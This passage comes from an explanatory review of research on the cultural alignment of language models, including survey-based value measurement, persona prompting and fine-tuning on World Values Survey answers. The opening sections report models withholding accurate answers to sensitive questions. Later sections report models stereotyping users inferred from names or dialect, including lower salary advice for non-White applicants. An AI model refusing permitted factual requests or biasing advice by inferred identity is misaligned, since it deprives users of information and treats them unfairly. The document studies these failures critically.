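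Zahraei and colleagues then estimated what the models would have answered if they had not refused. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. When a model refused, they took its probabilities for the permitted answers, scaled them to add up to 1 and used them to calculate an average answer. They scored this answer as 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ length of the scale. If the survey average is 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model's answer is 2, the score is 1 − 1.2/3, or 0.6.

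On the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. The withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models with safety training. In one open model, OLMo 3 32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 per cent over three stages of training, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose slightly. This fits the idea that training added a filter without changing the underlying information.

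The difference of 0.028 is small, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Some of it may exist because the refused questions, which are mostly different from the answered ones, are easier to predict. For example, models refused questions about homosexuality most often but were fairly accurate when they answered. When the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the difference in average scores disappeared. Suppression also doesn't explain every failure, since models readily gave wrong answers to nine of the 29 questions, mainly ones about gender equality. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions barely more often than harmless ones and was the most accurate model on the sensitive ones, so a developer can apparently avoid the problem.

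Whether a refusal is a loss depends on the request, which the survey score doesn't take into account. Someone who asks how most Jordanians view homosexuality wants a fact about public opinion, and a refusal withholds it. But a parent who asks for advice about a gay son may be better off if the model doesn't present the majority's view as guidance.

### How question format changes a model's apparent culture

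All these results assume that a model has stable values for a questionnaire to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the format of 180 survey questions, putting "very important" first or last in the list of options and requiring the model to reply either with a number or with the words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 (one standard deviation) on a scale from 0 to 1.

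Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose a side on a four-point scale. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. In another test, models chose between cover letters expressing opposite cultural values. Telling the models to give reasons first shifted their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

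The same researchers tested cultural prompting for 15 countries. The models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. With automatically improved prompts, they were about twice as far. By this measure, the people of any other country were a better guide to a country than a model told to represent it. Some of that gap probably comes from the method. National averages lie close together because averaging removes extreme views, so one real Jordanian might also be far from the Jordanian average.

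Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied similar checks to the map that Tao and colleagues had used. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means the noise was greater than the differences researchers want to interpret. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one small model by 2.4 units on the map, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the original study. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

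Two of the 12 models refused so many questions that the researchers could not place them on the map. One was AceGPT, a model made for Arabic speakers, which would not answer the question about national pride.

The general lean holds up under these checks. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map. Every prompt was in English, which may contribute to this lean. The claim that GPT-4o is closest to Finland does not hold up, because small changes in wording could make another country the closest. The improvement for Jordan, 3.74 units, is larger than any effect of tone Nguyen and Ahmad measured. The loss for Finland, 2.23 units, is slightly smaller than the largest tone effect, so it needs more caution.

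Models' rankings are also more stable than their exact scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices, and varied the subject and the role the model played. It also tested 11 of the models with a Russian translation and a second randomness setting. Scores shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. A buyer could therefore use such a test to find the more traditional of two models, but not to certify that either has a particular country's values.

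Even a stable score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the values that models expressed in a questionnaire barely correlated (0.04) with those in their free-text answers about situations. Khan and colleagues do not consider survey tests fundamentally invalid, but recommend that researchers choose their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. For a chatbot that gives advice, tests of the advice itself, like Jeripity Venkata's, are more relevant, provided that people do the rating.

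### The country as the unit of culture

Even with better questionnaires, a country's average might be the wrong target. Suppose half of a country thinks divorce is never justifiable and answers 1 on a ten-point scale, while the other half thinks it always is and answers 10. The average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 or 6 is nearly perfect by the map's standard, but nobody in the country holds that view. The wording Tao and colleagues used also leaves out immigrants, because it specifies a person "born in" and "living in" the same country.

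Models often fail to distinguish between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of the scales, while the survey results were more spread out. When Zahraei and colleagues asked their questions in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 per cent of questions, compared with 46.5 per cent in English.

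Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to the whole approach. They argue that people remake culture in their dealings with one another, and that lists of facts and values sorted by nationality, such as "Singaporeans value being on time", turn it into fixed stereotypes. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid. Only the wink is a message, and an observer has to know the situation to tell them apart. By analogy, they want "thick outputs", answers that reflect what something means in its setting, such as the respect that a form of address conveys.

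One paper argues that a culturally aligned answer has to start from the cultural cues and intentions in the user's own message, so only a particular exchange can be culturally aligned, not a model in general. It proposes replacing most scoring with interviews and close observation of people using the systems. That would catch failures that a country average hides, but it is slow, and the paper does not test the method.

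The reply is that the uncorrected default is coarse too. A user in Amman who gets answers based on Finnish assumptions is still poorly served, even though nobody has stereotyped Jordanians. Orlowski and colleagues ask only for "sufficient alignment", and compare any model of culture to a flat map of a globe, which always distorts something. For Jordan, the correction moved GPT-4o most of the way to the survey average. But the same kind of prompt failed for France, and the Japanese case suggests that naming a country can lead a model to use an outdated image of it.

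Asking a model to answer as a person from a given country works best for questions about what most people there think, when the model's default answers are far from theirs and someone has checked that the prompt brings them closer. It is less useful for personal advice. A woman in Amman who describes her marriage and asks whether to leave her husband has already told the model more about herself than the word "Jordan" would add.

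## Giving a model the user's demographic profile

Developers can give a model a profile of the user, a short list of facts that the system places before each question. The profile can include the user's age, schooling and work, which a country's name doesn't reveal. Developers hope that a 57-year-old clerk will then get answers that suit him better than those meant for an average citizen. Comparing the model's answers with a country's average can't show whether this happens, because the answers can match the average well and still be very wrong about individuals.

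Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared models with individuals instead. They took 1,000 anonymous respondents from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the respondent and answered from its "general perspective". In the second, it received the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received up to five exchanges in which the respondent appeared to ask a chatbot for career or investment advice and mentioned the same facts. In one example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. GPT-5 wrote the user's side of these conversations from the respondents' profiles.

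### Measuring accuracy and homogenisation

The accuracy score is the correlation between a model's answers and the person's own, averaged over all 1,000 people. If *m* stands for the model's answers, *h* for the human's, and a bar for an average over the questions, the correlation for one person is

*r* = Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)(*hᵢ* − *h̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)² × Σ(*hᵢ* − *h̄*)²)

It is 1 when the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when they are unrelated.

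The homogenisation rate is the share of people whose modelled answers lie nearer to the centre of their group than their real answers do. The centre, *g*, is the group's median answer to each question. A person counts if

√Σ(*mᵢ* − *gᵢ*)² < √Σ(*hᵢ* − *gᵢ*)²

Zhong and colleagues calculated this rate separately for each of the six attributes and averaged the results.

Suppose a clerk answers three ten-point questions with 2, 9 and 4, and a model given his profile answers 4, 7 and 4. Both sets average 5. The clerk's answers differ from that average by −3, 4 and −1, and the model's by −1, 2 and −1. The top of the fraction is 3 + 8 + 1 = 12 and the bottom is √(6 × 26), or about 12.5, so the correlation is 0.96. The model scores almost perfectly despite missing two of the three answers by two points, because correlation depends on the pattern of the answers, not on how extreme they are.

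If the median answers in the clerk's group are 5, 7 and 5, the model's answers are √(1 + 0 + 1), or 1.4, from the centre, and the clerk's own answers are √(9 + 4 + 1), or 3.7, from it. He therefore counts as someone the model pulled towards his group.

The researchers compare the rate with a human baseline of about 50 per cent, which they got by replacing each person's answers with those of another member of the same group. The baseline is about half because either of two people picked at random from a group is equally likely to be nearer the centre. A model that got everyone exactly right would have a rate of zero, but a low rate doesn't prove accuracy. A model that exaggerated the clerk's views to 1, 10 and 4 would also be wrong about him, but that error wouldn't count towards the rate.

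### What the profiles changed

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
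| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models. The two models with the lowest initial scores gained the most. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029, but it pulled 80.8 per cent of people towards their group's centre. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was more accurate with a profile and homogenised more.

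Homogenisation fell in all seven models when conversations replaced profiles. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a short list of labels makes a model fall back on a group prototype, while the details of a conversation partly override it. They recommend that chatbots remember a user's past conversations instead of demographic labels.

That may be good advice, but this experiment only weakly supports it. When GPT-5.1 was given conversations, its accuracy was 0.539 for career advice and 0.574 for investment advice, both lower than with no information. Its answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person. This isn't surprising, because GPT-5 had made up the personal details, and the real clerk, for example, may have had no interest in a short course.

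Two of the paper's three other measures also go against its conclusion for most models. When conversations replaced profiles, five models' answers moved further toward the middle of the group, on average, relative to people's own answers. This average pull can grow while the rate falls because the rate only counts people, while the average gives more weight to those whose own views are extreme. The spread of answers within groups also shrank in every model except GPT-5.1. The third measure fits the paper's conclusion, because the differences between groups were smaller with conversations in all seven models.

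The instructions also changed between conditions. With a profile, a model had to give "personalized responses", but with a conversation it had to adopt the user's perspective and answer a question that began "Assume you are me". Wedgwood and colleagues found that such changes alone can affect how well a model matches survey answers. In a smaller test on career advice, GPT-5.1's rate also varied with the length of the conversation. It was 85 per cent after one exchange and 81 per cent after three, but 24 per cent with the full conversation. Qwen2.5 72B stayed above 70 per cent throughout. In a check on 80 real conversations from the PRISM dataset, three of four models moved away from the centre, but the check measured only that distance and not accuracy.

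### Stereotypes or middling answers

A model could also get a high homogenisation rate without using the profile. Suppose it gives every user the cautious answers 5, 6 and 5, whatever their profile. Those answers still have a correlation of 0.96 with the clerk's and are at a distance of only 1 from his group's centre, so he counts as homogenised.

Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test to deal with this possibility. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times for each model and attribute, so that a graduate might count as someone with only primary schooling, and recalculated the rate each time. If a model's answers had nothing to do with people's real groups, the real labels should give about the same rate as the shuffled ones. They expressed the difference as *z* = (*R* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*, where *R* is the real rate, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled rates.

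For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real rate was higher than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled rates on all six attributes, with average *z* scores from 4.67 to 8.09. For those models, the test rules out chance and a uniform habit of middling answers as the whole explanation. It doesn't show how much of the rate comes from group membership, because the paper never gives *μ*. If GPT-5.1's rate with shuffled labels were 75 per cent, group membership would explain only about six of its 80.8 points. Qwen2.5 7B homogenised 69.4 per cent of people, but its rate passed the test on only three of the six attributes, so much of that rate probably had little to do with people's groups.

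Comparing groups with one another separates the two explanations better, because stereotypes usually exaggerate the differences between groups, whereas middling answers shrink them. When given profiles, Qwen2.5 72B made the differences 1.46 times their real size and QwQ-32B made them 1.77 times, which looks like stereotyping in the ordinary sense. GPT-5.1 kept the differences close to their real size, at 0.95 times, but made people within each group too alike, with only 55 per cent of the real spread.

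Some of that likeness is unavoidable. When a model has only six facts about a person, the typical answer among people who share them is often the best guess, and a careful statistician's predictions would also vary less than real people's answers. Zhong and colleagues call the result stereotyping, but a bare profile gives a model hardly any evidence about the individual to disregard. The harm comes when a chatbot treats the guess as knowledge of the user, for example by advising the clerk as if he must share the typical clerk's view of divorce.

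The groups also combine many national cultures. Each consists either of people from all over the world of similar age, education, occupation, class or immigration status, or of everyone on a continent. The centre for Asia mixes Jordanian answers with Japanese ones. The centres of such broad groups probably lie close to the middle of the whole sample, which makes it harder to tell stereotyped answers from middling ones. The study also can't show whether the word "Jordan" moves the model's answers for a Jordanian towards a stereotype of Jordanians.

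The accuracy score has a related problem. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a model can achieve a high correlation across questions just by predicting which questions get high answers from people in general. In the survey, for instance, nearly everyone rates family as more important than politics. Ten-point questions also get higher numbers than four-point ones, and Zhong and colleagues' formula doesn't correct for this, so part of each model's score may come from the differences in scale. They also don't report the score for giving everybody the average human answer, which would be a useful comparison.

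Ahn and colleagues made that comparison in four other datasets, and the average answer was more accurate than the models' predictions in all four. They then subtracted the average from both the predictions and the real answers, to measure how well a model predicted each person's differences from the average. In the largest set of comparisons between profiles, GPT-4.1 accounted for 2.2 per cent of the remaining variation when given a demographic profile, and 4.4 per cent when given a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. When people in one dataset answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 per cent of the variation persisted, so most of it reflected stable views that the profiles didn't reveal.

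Other work also suggests that these models tend to give middling answers in general. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers to World Values Survey questions vary too little and that their bias differs by topic. According to *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), adding a person's background to the prompt makes simulated survey answers more valid but leaves their range too narrow.

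### Cultures inferred from names and other cues

Users who fill in a profile have at least chosen to share it, but models can also guess a user's background from details given for another reason. The most common such detail may be a first name, which people include when they want help with an email. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis that found the user's name to be the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory.

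Pawar and colleagues tested how models respond to a user's name, using the 30 most popular first names from each of 30 countries. They put "My name is" and the name before general English-language questions about food, clothing and traditions. Another language model judged whether each answer presumed a particular culture, based mainly on the answer's first suggestion. Its judgements matched people's in 91 per cent of a sample of 300. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which answers presumed the same culture without a name in the prompt from the rate with one.

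Most answers didn't change much. The share of clothing answers that leaned towards the name's culture rose from 0.1 to 5 per cent. But for names from Japan, Korea and India, the increase was between 20 and 35 percentage points. A man named Takashi may welcome a suggestion of sushi if he lives in Osaka, but find it tiresome if his family has been in São Paulo for three generations.

The models made a different mistake with names that several countries share. The name Maria led to Mexican suggestions in 11.5 per cent of answers and American ones in 9.1 per cent, but to Portuguese ones in only 0.8 per cent. When the models had to name one country of origin, they assigned 92.5 per cent of the Canadian names to another country, even though they had listed Canada as a possibility. A Portuguese Maria may therefore get advice meant for a Mexican, which is worse than no adaptation.

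Food and hobbies can have the same effect as names. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), simulated users mentioned things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup. Three small open models inferred race and gender from these hints. For several groups, the inference persisted even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026), similar hints appeared in conversations that ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa, changed the recommendations of all five models tested. Hints that the user was White did not change any model's recommendations, which suggests that the models already treated the user as White by default.

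Models don't always use what they infer about a user, even when it would help. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models would give a French user a temperature in Celsius and an American one in Fahrenheit. The models identified the country about 80 per cent of the time from a single clue, such as a French shop or the format of a phone number, and almost always from two. They chose the right unit much less often, unless instructed to work out the user's background first. Using local units is about the safest way to adapt a response, since everyone in a country can read them whatever they believe.

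The evidence is more mixed for advice with serious consequences. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reported that signs of identity in users' writing changed medical, legal and political answers, and led to lower salary recommendations for non-White applicants. But in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues placed similar questions after real conversations and found only small differences between groups. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about 360 dollars a year. Individual conversations could change the figure by up to 20,000 dollars, and the topic of the conversation predicted the answers better than the user's background did. When Kimi K2.6, a strong recent model, guessed seven of the users' traits, it did no better on five of them, including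 religion and ethnicity, than if it had always named the largest group.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers who plant stereotyped hints make the inference easy. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of cue across 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and law in the United States. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 per cent of the time when a stored note stated their race. It identified them from 9 to 36 per cent of names, depending on the list, from 10 per cent of prompts in African American English, and from under 2 per cent of real chat histories.

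Dialect could change a model's advice even when the model hadn't guessed the writer's race. The small open model OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than the other two models' did. The cause was presumably the wording itself. A company could therefore stop its model from guessing users' race and still give worse advice to people who write in a dialect.

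The choice of cue can also reverse a study's conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a test with only one kind of cue would get the direction of a racial difference wrong about a third of the time. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues) compared six kinds of cue across seven models and found that the choice can change the findings on bias.

Stating a user's trait explicitly may do more harm than leaving it to show in their writing. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when the prompt identified someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. A profile that lists "speaks Bavarian" could therefore increase bias against a user even if their spelling already reveals the dialect.

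Telling a model to ignore the user's background doesn't reliably reduce stereotyping. When Yan and colleagues tried this, the instruction sometimes increased it. Suppressing the pattern of internal activity linked to a demographic cue worked at least as well, and often better, but sometimes changed the effects of other cues too. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which someone using a chatbot through a website doesn't have.

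## Fine-tuning models on national survey answers

Suppose 60 per cent of a group answer yes to a survey question and 40 per cent answer no. A model that predicts yes for everyone matches 60 per cent of them. A model that predicts yes for a random 60 per cent and no for the rest matches only 52 per cent, because it correctly predicts yes for 36 per cent of the group (0.6 × 0.6) and no for 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). The second model reproduces the group's split exactly but scores lower. A score that counts matches with individuals therefore rewards a model for never giving the minority's answer.

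Researchers often use such scores to judge models they have fine-tuned on survey answers. Each training example usually contains a description of a real respondent, a question and the answer that person gave. Many survey questions divide people, so the scoring problem matters. On nearly half of the World Values Survey's questions, Americans are at least as divided as if they had split evenly among nearly three answers, according to figures in *DVMap* (2026).

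### Closer to individuals but less varied

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured what this training gains and loses. They used six open models that are small by current standards, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The test covered 80 World Values Survey respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Tajikistan, Uruguay, Russia and New Zealand. For each respondent, the model received a persona listing their country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. It then answered questions on 31 topics, such as trust in foreigners and whether officials count votes fairly.

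The researchers trained the models on 24,324 examples from 20 respondents per country, none of whom were in the test. The training and test data covered the same 31 topics, so the test measures how the models handle new people but not new questions. The researchers also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian answers.

Both of their scores start from the similarity of two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂. If the question has *k* options in a natural order, the similarity is

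*S* = 1 − |*y*₁ − *y*₂| ÷ (*k* − 1)

For options without an order, *S* is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average *S* between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 − *S* between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. The paper multiplies both by 100.

Suppose a Jordanian woman chose the first of four ordered options, and the model, given her persona, chooses the third. The answers are two steps apart out of a possible three, so the similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If the model also chooses the third option for a Serbian man, that pair of answers adds nothing to the model's measured diversity.

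Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell from at least 17.5 to below 11 in every model, while the real respondents' diversity was 37.9. The table shows the versions trained on all 14 countries.

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Majority choice rate, before → after | Options used per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
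| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

Without the American and Australian data, Gemma 2's diversity fell to 0.5, which means it gave almost the same answers for everyone in the world.

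The human diversity figure also provides a baseline for judging the gains in alignment. If two people from different countries differ by 37.9 points on average, their similarity is 62.1. Mistral's alignment was 69.9 after training without the American and Australian data. So the model, given a person's country, age, sex, class and education, matched that person's answers only about 8 points better than a random person from another country would.

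### Whether the models follow the majority

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to anchoring to the majority. Their evidence is the majority choice rate, the share of a model's answers that match the most common human choice. This rate rose in every model and exceeded the human rate of 50 per cent in nine of the 12 fine-tuned versions. Meanwhile, the number of different options a model used for a question fell towards one.

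The two measures together suggest that a model can settle on a single answer that is not the majority's. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a majority choice rate of 100 per cent. Qwen2.5 used hardly more than one option per question but matched the majority only 55.6 per cent of the time. For example, when asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for every persona.

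Zhang and colleagues suggest that models default to a moderate option because it is close to many people's answers, but that can't fully explain this result. When more than half of people choose one option, that option is on average the closest to everyone's answers, so "somewhat" would have scored better. The training data may be partly responsible, because the researchers deliberately chose respondents with varied answers, and these respondents may not have been typical. The models sometimes missed both the majority's view and the minority's.

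The paper also warns that fine-tuning harms people whom models already serve badly. Its example is the Nigerian persona group with the lowest alignment, whose score with Qwen2.5 fell from 51.52 to 37.59. But with the full training data, the group's score fell in only three of the six models (in one by less than half a per cent) and rose in the other three. It fell in all six when the training data left out the United States and Australia, and the paper doesn't explain why removing Western answers would lower this group's score. The researchers picked the group for its low scores, so its results are weak evidence of how the training affects Nigerians in general.

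### The proposed cause inside the models

Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that use few independent dimensions, which is known as low-rank bias. Zhang and colleagues propose that the original training has already fixed most of a model's dimensions, so fine-tuning has to fit all the differences between cultures into the few that remain, and the fainter differences disappear.

To look for this, they recorded for every question the 100 most active neurons in each layer of the model, then combined the lists. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons on the combined list before fine-tuning were still on it afterwards. For most models, the number of newly active neurons was less than half the number on the original list.

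This is weak evidence for the proposed cause. A model that gives nearly the same answer to everyone may need fewer neurons, so the flattening could have caused the narrowing. Counting active neurons also doesn't measure how many independent dimensions they represent. The paper doesn't report fine-tuning the same models on something unrelated to culture, which would help show whether their neurons change just as much. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish a cause.

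### Disagreement within a country

The diversity score compares personas from different countries, so it doesn't measure disagreement within a country. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in another says no, diversity is 100, even though everyone agrees within each country. Two countries with the same 60 to 40 split of opinion would still score 48, because two people from different countries would disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The human figure of 37.9 therefore mixes differences between cultures with disagreement between individuals, and the score can't show which of the two the models lost.

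In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured disagreement within countries by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers in each country by that of real people's answers. A result of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as real people's, and 0 means it gave the same answer for everyone in that country. The test covered 12 countries and six questions left out of the training. The personas were about 60 words long and described each person's outlook as well as their age and sex.

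The most accurate model was Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on survey answers. It predicted 57.9 per cent of answers correctly but kept only half of the spread in people's answers. It kept 87 per cent of the spread for Britain and 11 per cent for Nigeria, yet it predicted Nigerians' answers more accurately (60.9 per cent) than Britons' (53.5 per cent). Judging the model by accuracy alone would therefore hide the loss of nearly all disagreement among Nigerians.

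Simple guesses do well on the same test. Predicting the most common answer in the whole sample for everybody would be right 52.6 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Predicting the most common answer in each person's country would be right 63.2 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models, but would show no variation within a country.

Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model makes one guess per person, as it was when models received bare profiles. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these personas would keep about 31 per cent of the spread on average. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model kept less than the estimate for each country, so it also lost differences it should have been able to infer from the personas.

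The training method, direct preference optimisation, is probably part of the reason. It shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Ziaei paired each respondent's own answer with a different answer from someone else. If a group splits 60 to 40 in favour of yes, 60 per cent of the pairs favour yes. According to the method's standard formula, complete training multiplies the odds of yes by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/*β*), where *β* limits how far the model may change. With Ziaei's setting of 0.05, that is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Training on a limited set of examples probably has a much smaller effect, but it still pushes a modest majority towards unanimity.

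That would also explain why random sampling didn't restore the lost answers. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model gives something other than its most likely answer. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed 3.7 per cent of Tulu's answers and increased the spread only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Ziaei also tried to reward a smaller model for matching the distribution of answers. The reward for an answer was its share among real respondents divided by the share of the most common answer. In the 60/40 group, yes scores 1 and no scores 0.67. Always saying yes therefore scores 1, while answering in proportion averages only 0.87. As expected under this reward, the spread fell, from 0.73 to 0.21.

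General training to follow instructions also contributed to the narrowing. The Llama model from which Tulu was made produced 1.22 times the human spread, equally for Western and other countries. The first stage of instruction training reduced the average ratio to 0.59 and opened a gap between the five Western countries (0.81) and the rest (0.43).

In one question, respondents rated how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10. Both the fine-tuned Tulu and GPT-4o answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. The models' answers misrepresent Kenyan opinion, but few people would want a chatbot to advise a Kenyan wife that beating her is ever justifiable.

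Larger models can lose variety too. Without any survey training, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4 kept 58 to 65 per cent of the spread in Ziaei's test. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three commercial models to predict how 340 Americans had answered a question on vaccine safety. About a quarter of the respondents had neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer for 5 per cent of them, Gemini 3 Flash for 1 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini for nobody. These results don't show how much more variety a leading model would lose if a developer fine-tuned it on national surveys. The questionnaires also can't show whether a model that gives less varied survey answers would give everyone the same advice in a conversation.

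### Training on the whole spread of answers

Fine-tuning doesn't have to favour the majority. In its ordinary form, it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real answer. If *q* is the probability of yes, the average penalty in the 60/40 group is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.6. It is much higher when the model is nearly certain of yes, because 40 per cent of people say no.

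Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this on four small models and three surveys, including the World Values Survey. For each question and demographic group, they calculated the chance that two independent answers would be the same, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the 60/40 group it is 0.52. They divided the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes made the ratios worse.

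Zhang and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning, with far more examples, and found the opposite. The most likely reason is that the two teams measured the models' answers differently. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which always produces the most likely answer, so a model that had correctly learned the 60/40 split would still have output yes for everyone. Skobelev and colleagues used the probabilities of all the options. A model may therefore have learned how common the minority's answer is even if it never gives that answer. A company whose chatbot always gives the most likely answer would get only the majority's answer, whether or not the model had learned the split.

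The second experiment also casts doubt on low-rank bias as the explanation. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adaptation, which restricts changes to a small number of dimensions, and variety still recovered. But a model can match the right amount of disagreement on their measure and still give the wrong opinions. One that reverses the split, with 40 per cent yes and 60 per cent no, has the same figure of 0.52.

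A more direct approach is to train on the percentages themselves. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a country, a World Values Survey question and the share of people there who chose each option. In Andorra, for instance, 15 per cent of people were very interested in politics and 28 per cent not at all. The training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

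Σ *p* log(*p* ÷ *q*)

where *p* is an option's real share, *q* is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum runs over all the options. It is zero only when every share is right, including those of unpopular answers.

For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the similarity between predicted and real answer distributions from 0.61 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity reached 0.88 for African countries absent from the training data, but only about 0.78 for new questions. Much of the improvement had little to do with culture, since the model still scored 0.79 when the researchers replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. It had mostly learned how answers are distributed among people in general, and the correct country added only 0.04. Its predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

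The method also works for groups within a country. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on the answers of 22 American subgroups, defined by traits such as education and political party. They measured error by how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For a small Llama model, the average error on new topics fell from 0.173 to 0.106, where the lowest error possible was 0.031 because of chance in sampling people. Predictions improved for every group. An older method, which combined several models each trained on one community's writing, predicted the most popular answer more often than a model that had not been fine-tuned, but its error was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from assuming that every answer was equally popular.

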